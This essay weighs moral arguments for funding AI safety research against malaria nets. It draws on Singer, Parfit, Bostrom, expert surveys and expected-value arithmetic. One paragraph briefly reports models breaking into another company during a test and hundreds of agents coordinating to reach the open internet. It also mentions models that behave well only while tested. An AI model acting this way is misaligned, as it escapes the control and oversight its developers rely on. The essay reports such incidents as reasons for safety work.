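# Moral justifications for investing in AI safety research

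## AI safety research and the ways of judging a gift

AI safety researchers try to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and to keep those systems from causing catastrophes. AI companies, governments and private donors all fund this work, and the donors give for different reasons. Some want to protect the very large number of people who may live in the future if humanity survives the coming decades. Others are concerned about people alive today, including themselves, who could die in a disaster. A third justification relies less on moral theory. Governments already pay to make roads and dams safer, and the same cost-benefit methods can be used to estimate how much making AI safer is worth. Anyone who gives for any of these reasons still has to consider whether the same money would do more good for people who are sick or hungry now.

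### What the money pays for

Much AI safety research is more ordinary than its reputation suggests. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, reports that most people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, while others log the failures of AI systems or study how models work and when they break. She adds that narrow research like this makes up much of the AI grantmaking of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

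People build modern AI models but still have to study how they work, because nobody writes them line by line. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data, and the result is a mass of numbers that they cannot read as they would read a program. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, try to work out which internal calculations lead to which answers. One hope is to catch a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

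Other safety work resembles accident investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. METR, an independent research group, then helped establish how hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

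Olvera's list also includes people who try to stop smugglers and buyers from evading export controls on chips. This is policy work, which donors often fund alongside research as "AI safety," but a claim about the value of one may not apply to the other.

AI safety research is meant to prevent disasters, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, lists four ways they could happen, taken from earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues. People might deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to make a deadly pathogen. Armies or companies might hand control to unsafe systems because their rivals are doing it. A developer might have an accident, or let a dangerous system leak or be stolen. Or people might fail to control a system far more intelligent than they are, which then pursues aims that nobody gave it.

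The results could differ greatly in size. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects. Humanity could, for example, permanently lose control of its future while most people went on living, and a calculation that counts only deaths would miss that outcome.

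### How likely informed people think it is

AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, ran the newest large survey of researchers, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the invitations went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

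In its general question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely further progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures. A chart that Hanania reproduces in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* shows that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, another quarter said 25% or more, and some said 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems about right for these estimates, but Portfolio also reports that 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, or much more, so there was a good deal of agreement on what to do.

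There are several reasons to treat the 10% with care. The general question has no deadline, so a donor cannot learn from it how much of the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years. It also combines extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less, and the answers were more than 18 months old when published. In the earlier 2023 round, covered in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized that round's framing and relayed the complaint that talk of speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms AI already causes.

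Individuals who speak in public tend to give higher estimates, often with a date or a condition. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's systems, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who give such interviews are not a random sample of the field.

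Forecasters give lower figures. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists and practised forecasters for numerical predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI this century at around 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Kauk notes that estimates in the tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten between the specialists and the "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction). In his own study, he put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating published polls, so their answer should not count as independent evidence.

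Some alarming headlines about AI rest on a much lower threshold than the death of most of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of those risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. The finding bears on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly at all on whether it will kill that many people.

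Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says people often discuss the risk of extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED piece, reports this criticism and her warning that using AI to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. Her criticism is fair, because the percentages given for extinction risk aren't based on a record of past cases, as the odds of a house fire are. But donors still have to decide where to give without a reliable number. Someone who gives everything to bed nets because nobody can measure the AI risk is acting as if that risk, or what research can do about it, were small.

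Any calculation should therefore use a range of estimates for the danger. If it assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the danger, its result is proportional to the danger assumed, so a researcher at the upper quartile of the AI Impacts survey will get a result 25 times as large as one at the lower quartile. Starting from 10% is reasonable enough, provided one repeats the calculation at 1% and 25% and remembers that the survey question had no end date.

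### What Singer's pond establishes

The best-known argument for giving to strangers comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote while people in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medicine. In his example, a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out, but his clothes will get muddy. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to save the child.

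Singer thinks two premises explain why. The first is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offers a milder version of the second premise, which requires us to act only when we would give up nothing morally significant, and thinks that even this would change how people in rich countries live. Neither premise depends on how far away the child is. Distance can make it harder to know who needs help or to get help there, but once a relief agency can do both, Singer sees no reason why a child ten thousand miles away should count for less than one in the next street. He also doesn't think the man at the pond is excused because other people are standing around doing nothing.

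This is the impartial view, that everyone's equal interests count equally, wherever they live. Many people think they owe more to their families and neighbours than to strangers, and some conclude that a principle which could require ordinary earners to give until it really hurts must be mistaken. But Singer's argument has done more than any other to make distant giving look like a duty, and people who fund AI safety often see themselves as extending it. They reason that if distance in space makes no difference, distance in time shouldn't either.

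An AI disaster in 2035 would kill people who are alive now, and the delay would not make their deaths any less bad. It also seems safe to count people not yet born who will exist whatever we do. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later, and the delay hardly excuses the carelessness.

The child in Singer's pond example will lose her life if nobody acts, but if humanity dies out, the generations that would have followed lose nothing in that sense, because they never exist. Singer tells us to prevent bad things, and whether the absence of those people is bad is disputed. Settling that requires a further premise about the worth of future people, which the pond example does not include.

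It is also harder to tell whether the condition "if we can prevent" is met here than it was in 1972. The man at the pond can see the child and knows he can reach her, but someone who pays for AI safety research doesn't know whether the catastrophe is coming or whether the research will help to stop it.

### Whether such a gift is altruistic

Singer's principle doesn't depend on why a person gives, but people who wonder whether a donation is altruistic are usually asking about the giver's reason. Altruism means acting for the good of others at some sacrifice to oneself. This definition contains three separate tests: whether the giver is acting for the sake of other people, whether other people in fact stand to gain, and whether the giver gives anything up.

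A gift can be judged by its motive, its cost to the giver, and its results, and these judgments often differ. A billionaire who pays for a hospital wing so that it will carry his name helps many patients, but his motive is poor and he will never notice the cost. A teacher who gives a tenth of her salary to a research project that leads nowhere has a good motive and makes a real sacrifice, but helps nobody. An AI company that pays for safety research may protect the public and also make its product sell better.

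A donor in Toronto who gives to AI safety research would be among the people her gift protects, since a rogue AI could threaten her too, whereas a bed net sent to the Congo gives her no protection. Her motive need not be worse for that, but the beneficiary test and the motive test have to be answered separately in her case. For a donor of bed nets, one answer will usually do for both.

### Expected value, and what it costs to save a life

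Some gifts almost certainly help a few people, while others might help a great many. Most people who calculate which is better use expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose one programme is sure to save 2 people, and another at the same price has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The first has an expected value of 2 lives, and the second has an expected value of 10 (0.01 × 1,000). Someone who goes by expected value will choose the second, even though it will probably save nobody. If its chance of success is really 0.1%, its expected value drops to 1 life, and the first programme is better by this measure.

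The value of a gift to AI safety research depends on how much the gift changes the probability of harm. An estimate that the risk is 10% doesn't help a donor unless she also has some idea how far her money would lower it. A drop from 10% to 9.9% is 0.1 percentage points, or one hundredth of the original risk, and whether research can achieve even that much is an empirical question.

Gifts to AI safety research are usually compared with gifts for malaria nets. *We should’ve done it in 1955*, a Giving What We Can fundraising page for two malaria charities, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's current estimate that it costs $5,000 on average to save a child's life from malaria. An older GiveWell table has a separate figure for nets of $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, based on 2021 costs and rounded up to the nearest $500. A figure between $5,000 and $5,500 is sensible for the comparison.

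GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) explains why saving a life cost about $4,500 at the prices of the time, though a malaria net cost only about $5 or $6. A gift of $4,500 buys and delivers about 1,000 nets. People use 795 of them, which protects 1,431 people. Of those people, 12 would ordinarily die in a year from all causes, and the nets reduce that to 11.4. Over the time the nets last, they prevent about 1.3 deaths, and GiveWell credits the donor with roughly one of these after allowing for money from other funders. The calculation leaves out the prevention of non-fatal illness and the higher earnings of children who grow up without malaria, so the nets do more good than the cost per life suggests.

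This too is an expected value. The nets slightly lower the death rate across well over a thousand people, and nobody can identify the child who would have died. Researchers have measured this reduction by comparing places with and without nets, but they have no such measurement for AI safety.

Malaria net campaigns also still need more money. GiveWell (2026) had directed more than $600 million to them by May 2026. It describes its $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has around 11% of the world's malaria deaths, as its largest ever. Even so, Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for its 2026 distributions at about $200 million.

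## Why human extinction might be worse than the deaths it causes

GiveWell judges malaria nets largely by the deaths they prevent. By that measure, human extinction would be as bad as about eight billion deaths, but many funders of AI safety research think this leaves out most of the loss. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them in horrible ways and too young. Extinction seems to differ in that nobody would be alive afterward. How much worse that makes it is disputed, and for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, the answer can matter more than any estimate of extinction risk.

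### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people then alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expects most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone is very much greater.

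Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. A count of deaths supports the majority view. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. Parfit's view is based on the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted one day, its first 5,000 years would take less than half a second. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilisation and live out the rest of that history, whereas extinction would end it.

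Parfit says two different groups would agree with him that human extinction would be worse than the deaths it causes. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, which extinction would cut enormously. Others care little about this sum but highly value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit had particular hopes for secular moral philosophy, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

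*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) argues against adding values of this second kind to the welfare of future people, because the two will conflict and there is no plausible way to settle the conflicts. For instance, one future might have brilliant science but poor lives, while another has comfortable people who discover nothing. This is a difficulty for the theory, but it matters little to a donor because extinction would prevent both futures.

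Parfit's ranking also depends on the survivors being able to recover. If their numbers never grew back, the 99% war would remove 99% of the people in every later generation. The step from peace to that war would then be larger than the step from that war to extinction, even for somebody who counts every future life. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, develop this objection with standard population models. They find that some other ways of helping people can have lasting benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. For example, a child who survives malaria may have children of her own, so saving her can add people to every later generation unless populations drift back to some fixed level.

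If Parfit is right, an AI disaster that kills everyone is in a different class from one that kills a great many people, and a donor should pay much more to prevent extinction.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates the loss in numbers and includes future lives beyond the Earth. The paper starts with what seems to be an argument for settling space quickly. Stars are now burning unused, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. Each year of delay in settling space therefore prevents some of those lives.

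His more cautious estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, and only flesh-and-blood humans. He takes it to have about 10¹³ stars and supposes that each could support 10¹⁰ people:

10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as over ten trillion. His estimate for minds that run on computers is higher, at 10³⁸ lives per century, because a star might power 10⁴² operations per second and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. He doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers, and comparisons between charities can use far smaller populations.

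Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because a delay would lose only a small fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do now might speed up or delay settling them by only years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

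Suppose space will support people for a billion years and each year is worth the same. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. A ten-year pause for safety work would make up for the lost decade if it raised the chance of survival by one hundred-millionth, or a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom says that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

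The calculation assumes that we can tell which actions raise the chance of survival, and by how much. It also depends on three moral or factual premises that a donor might reject: that future lives would be good on balance, that adding happy people makes the world better, and that a benefit counts just as much if it comes later.

### Would the future be good?

Bostrom thinks it is a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. People commonly suppose that most lives are worthwhile even now, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could surely provide decent conditions. But it might not do so. According to a book passage reproduced on the blog Delight Springs (2026), human extinction would be a tragedy but would also end the massive suffering people cause, most of it to animals. In the online discussion *Debate Depopulation Matters*, a commenter objects that doubling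 the population would raise the number of people with depression from 280 million to 560 million.

People generally give suffering extra weight. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. On that view, a future with equal numbers of each would be worse than no future.

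Bostrom's argument still holds under moderate pessimism about the future. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 40% chance of an equally bad one worth −100. The expected value is 60 − 40 = 20, a fifth of the value of a certainly good future, and a fifth of an astronomical number is still astronomical. The argument fails only for someone who thinks bad futures are at least as likely as good ones, or much more extreme. That person still has a reason to fund research that makes a terrible future less likely, but not research that only makes survival more likely.

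Bostrom's higher estimate raises a complication specific to AI. If wellbeing matters whoever has it, a civilisation of AI systems with good lives would preserve much of the future's value even if it displaced us. Nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, so this is a poor reason to be relaxed about extinction.

### Does adding happy people make the world better?

Bostrom's main argument relies on the total view, according to which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so additional happy lives make it better. Many people instead hold a person-affecting view, according to which what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, usually those who already exist. On such a view, the generations that extinction would prevent don't count.

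Bostrom estimates that, on a person-affecting view, extinction in 2003 would have meant a loss of 240 billion years of life, an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. At today's population, it would be about 320 billion. He considers the loss comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction is one very important cause among several.

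Bostrom then supposes there is a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, perhaps for billions of years. That could make survival enormously valuable again, this time for existing people. It also gives them a reason to want the technology soon, before they die of old age. Bostrom returned to this conflict between speed and safety in 2026.

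The main objection to person-affecting views is Parfit's non-identity problem. In his example of a child who steps on broken glass, the child would have been born whether or not somebody left the glass there. Large decisions, however, affect who is born, because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive, and a child conceived at another time would be another person. In *The Further Future*, a community chooses a risky energy policy that is safe for two centuries and makes people somewhat richer. Then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. By that time the policy has changed so many lives that none of the victims would have existed under the safer one. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

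Almost everyone still thinks there is something wrong with the choice. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan sees the same difficulty in carbon emissions, which will bring droughts and floods to people a century from now. He says nobody sane doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause these disasters. A view that counts only harm to particular people can't easily explain those reasons. Parfit concluded that we need a principle about how many people live and how well, whoever they turn out to be.

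This objection is strong, but it doesn't establish the total view. Someone can condemn the risky policy because they think it is better if the people alive in 2226, whoever they are, live well. That compares two futures that both contain people, and leaves open whether an empty planet would be worse than either.

Some people think that the misery of a possible child is a reason not to have the child, but that her happiness is no reason to have her. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, and if the happy lives do nothing to offset them, extinction can seem like an improvement. Mogensen argues that the Asymmetry does not support the view that people should stop having children. If he is wrong, most people who accept the Asymmetry will want to revise it.

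The total view has an awkward implication of its own, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. *Parfit’s Puzzle* (Kitcher, 2000) illustrates it with ten billion people who have very good lives. If each has a wellbeing of 100, their total is one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks the larger population higher.

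Some utilitarians accept this and say that our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. Another response is to cap how much value extra happy people can add. Parfit rejects the cap because it has no counterpart for suffering. If happiness eventually stops adding value but suffering never stops subtracting it, a large enough population will be bad overall even if only a tiny proportion of its people are miserable. He also rejects average wellbeing as the measure. He hoped that somebody would find a better principle, which he called "Theory X", and admitted that he had failed to do so.

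A donor can believe extinction would be a great loss without waiting for Theory X. The repugnant conclusion comes from trading quality of life against numbers of people, and one can reject that trade and still prefer a world with many happy people to an empty one. Bostrom similarly replies that his argument needs only some significant part of what is valuable to keep adding up as the population grows. But this weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion. If the trillionth happy person adds much less value than the first, extinction is still worse than the deaths it causes, but perhaps by a factor of ten rather than a trillion, and a malaria charity may then still be the better use of the donor's money.

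### Does a later date count for less?

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At 1% a year, a death 1,000 years from now counts for about a 21,000th of a death today. If the population stayed at eight billion for the next billion years, all those years together would count for about as much as 100 undiscounted years. Extinction would then mean the loss of the equivalent of some 800 billion years of life, only a few times what the people alive would lose, and Parfit's argument would be much weaker.

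Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some time-discounting, but a fixed yearly rate would have to be tiny. Even 0.1% a year divides the value of anything 100,000 years away by more than 10⁴³, which outweighs his 10³⁸ lives per century. Settling the Virgo Supercluster would take far longer than 100,000 years, since even light takes far longer than that to cross it.

There is a good case that when people live makes no difference to how much their lives matter. A person in the year 1026 who discounted future lives at 1% a year would have valued one life in her own time above 20,000 of ours, and it is hard to see what would have justified this. Someone who wants to favour her children and grandchildren can do so because they are hers, without discounting lives by date.

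People also discount the future for reasons that have nothing to do with pure time preference. A thousand dollars will matter less to our descendants if they are richer than we are, though their pain won't hurt less. Another reason is that the future may never arrive. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how this risk affects people's choices and finds that the risk of extinction always makes them more impatient. The risk of their own death has a weaker effect, because they can partly make up for it by having children.

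The chance that humanity won't survive should be included in the probabilities, and also discounting future value for it counts it twice. Even counted once, it can considerably reduce how long we should expect humanity to last. With a steady 0.1% risk of extinction every year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years rather than a billion. The philosopher David Thorstad has based an important objection on this.

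### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. They then asked people who had ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

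Other participants were randomly assigned altered versions. One was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people sterile but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave no future. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

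| Sample | Plain question | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget about the long term, and the higher figures for zebras and for the reminder support this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the reminder spelled out Parfit's reason and half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him. The answers about sterility are also hard to reconcile with the total view. Sterility kills nobody, so almost the only thing at stake is the people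 who would have come later, yet fewer than half of participants thought that making everyone sterile was a bigger step than making 80% sterile. The American figure was not significantly different from the one for the plain question.

The large rise in the last column shows that people's answers depend on what they expect the future to be like. In an earlier US survey by the same team, participants who were given no such story expected the future to be about as good as the present. The version with the very good future also told people that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever, which the plain question did not mention. Some participants may have been thinking like Parfit's lovers of art and science, and the experiment can't separate them from the utilitarians.

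*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simplest part of this work, the question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison of three outcomes. Schubert and colleagues had found that 78% of Americans in their sample called extinction bad. In the newer surveys, from 2022 to 2024, 69% and 66% of two American samples said so, as did 70% of a Chinese one. Between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Caviola worked on both projects, so this isn't a fully independent check.

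When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. The researchers also trained some people in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes and told them to use it. The trained group's priorities were nearly identical to those of people without the training, though its median estimate of the risk was 5% rather than 12%.

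## A hundred dollars for bed nets or for AI safety

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares $100 spent on malaria nets with $100 spent on AI safety. It defends strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. By its most cautious estimate of the number of future people, the money for AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as the money for nets. The figures below come from the 2021 paper, a version of which is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

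### The multiplication

Greaves and MacAskill assume that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. At GiveWell's current figure of $5,000, it would save 0.02, which doesn't affect what follows. Greaves and MacAskill treat their figure as a rough upper limit on the good that $100 can do in the next hundred years or so. Open Philanthropy had tried hard to find a better way to help people and had struggled. The comparison leaves out animals in factory farms, for whom the same money might do more, and any effects the nets have on later centuries.

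For AI they need two more numbers. They put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1% or more. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. A billion dollars therefore lowers the risk by

0.1% × 1% = 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000

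A billion dollars is ten million gifts of $100. If each gift does an equal share of the work, it lowers the risk by

1/100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion

The last step is to multiply this by the number of people expected to live if there is no catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of that number.

| Expected future people | Value of $100 for AI safety | Compared with nets |
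|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion lives | 40 trillion times as much |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million lives | 40 million times as much |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 lives | 4,000 times as much |

A bed net saves a child who already exists, while most of the 100 lives in the middle column belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill count both kinds of life equally because they assume the total view at this stage of the argument. They also reject pure time preference, and say that even a modest rate of it would defeat the argument.

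Crediting small donors with an equal share of what a billion dollars would achieve seems fair, though it may understate the effect of their gifts. Greaves and MacAskill expect diminishing returns because sensible funders pay for the best projects first, so the first gifts should achieve more than an equal share and later ones less. For the same reason, they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold in a world that already spent 10% of its income on protecting the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly point out that the usual arguments apply only to additional spending on a small set of risks.

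### Where the future people come from

In the restricted estimate, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which is around a million years, or 10⁴ centuries. At 10¹⁰ lives per century, the total is 10¹⁴ lives. Ten billion lives a century is a reasonable assumption, since eight billion people are alive now and the United Nations expects the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

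In a *Summary* of the paper, Thornley reaches the same total differently. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10⁷ centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 10¹⁷ people, and a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts that long is enough for an expected total of 10¹⁴.

The larger estimates depend on people settling space or on conscious computer programs. Greaves and MacAskill count such programs as people if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. They take the following scenarios from work by Toby Newberry.

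| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital people | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital people | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously usually determines the expected number of future people. Somebody who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to the Solar System scenario without digital people, and no chance to anything larger, has an expected 10²⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁸ future people, which is one way to get the low estimate. A 0.1% chance of the same scenario gives the main estimate, 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable person should expect at least that many.

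Pessimism about survival does little to lower the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves that number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it 100 times the restricted estimate.

Philosophers disagree about whether a long habitable future makes a large population likely. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that a billion years is 3,000 times as long as our species has existed. He also cites Thorstad's arguments that this doesn't show that the expected number of people is very large, though he finds Richard Chappell's reply persuasive. Greaves and MacAskill mention in a footnote that richer societies have fewer children and that the world's population might decline indefinitely after 2100, a possibility that deserves more attention. At ten billion lives a century, about 100 million people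 are born each year. If that number fell by 1% a year forever, only about ten billion more people would ever be born, and a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk to them would be worth 0.01 lives, less than the nets would save. The restricted estimate therefore requires at least a fair chance that birth rates will eventually recover.

### Measurement and judgement

The cost of nets is the only number in the comparison based on trials. The 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe is a cautious judgement by Greaves and MacAskill, who drew on surveys in which experts put the chance at between 1% and 10% and chose a tenth of the bottom of that range. The median in the newest AI Impacts survey is 10%, a hundred times their figure, although that question did not specify a date by which the catastrophe would occur.

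The other AI figure, that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of catastrophes, has much less support. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. At the time, the only major foundation with a focus on AI was spending under $30 million a year on it, so a billion dollars would have lasted more than thirty years. It doesn't sound absurd that thirty years of well-chosen grants would prevent one disaster in a hundred, but we can't check this estimate because nobody has verifiably averted an AI catastrophe.

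On the restricted estimate, the AI inputs could together be 4,000 times too high before nets became the better gift. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which their argument fails. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001% and a billion dollars would prevent only 0.001% of catastrophes, then with 10¹⁴ future people, $100 is worth 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable. The chance of catastrophe does look far too low, since so many researchers put it above 1%. It is easier to believe that a billion dollars might achieve almost nothing, because research can miss the problem. But if the chance of catastrophe goes back up to 0.1% and a billion dollars would still prevent only 0.001% of catastrophes, the gift is worth 0.1 lives, four times as much as the nets. To prefer nets on these numbers, a donor has to believe that the research is close to useless, or that it does harm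 as often as good.

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics, where more can be measured. NASA's search for dangerous asteroids cost $71 million up to 2012 and found over 90% of those at least a kilometre across. They put the chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century at 1 in 150 million, and the cost of finding any that remain at $1.2 billion at most. For pandemics, they use a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that chance by a hundredth.

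| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion lives | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term deaths only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The estimated benefit is smallest for asteroids, which have the best evidence, and largest for AI, which has the least. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats bed nets. AI safety may really offer the largest benefit, since astronomers can rule out most asteroid impacts and nobody can rule out an AI disaster in the same way. But we would see the same pattern if people's guesses tended to be generous wherever there was no data to correct them. I would treat the 100 lives as the most the restricted case supports.

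### Persistent states

The effects of most actions fade with time. A new road or a tax reform makes a difference for some decades, but after a thousand years nobody could say whether the world was better for it. Greaves and MacAskill call this "washing out". If it applied to AI safety, multiplying by 10¹⁴ people would be a mistake, because the donation would affect only the first few generations of them.

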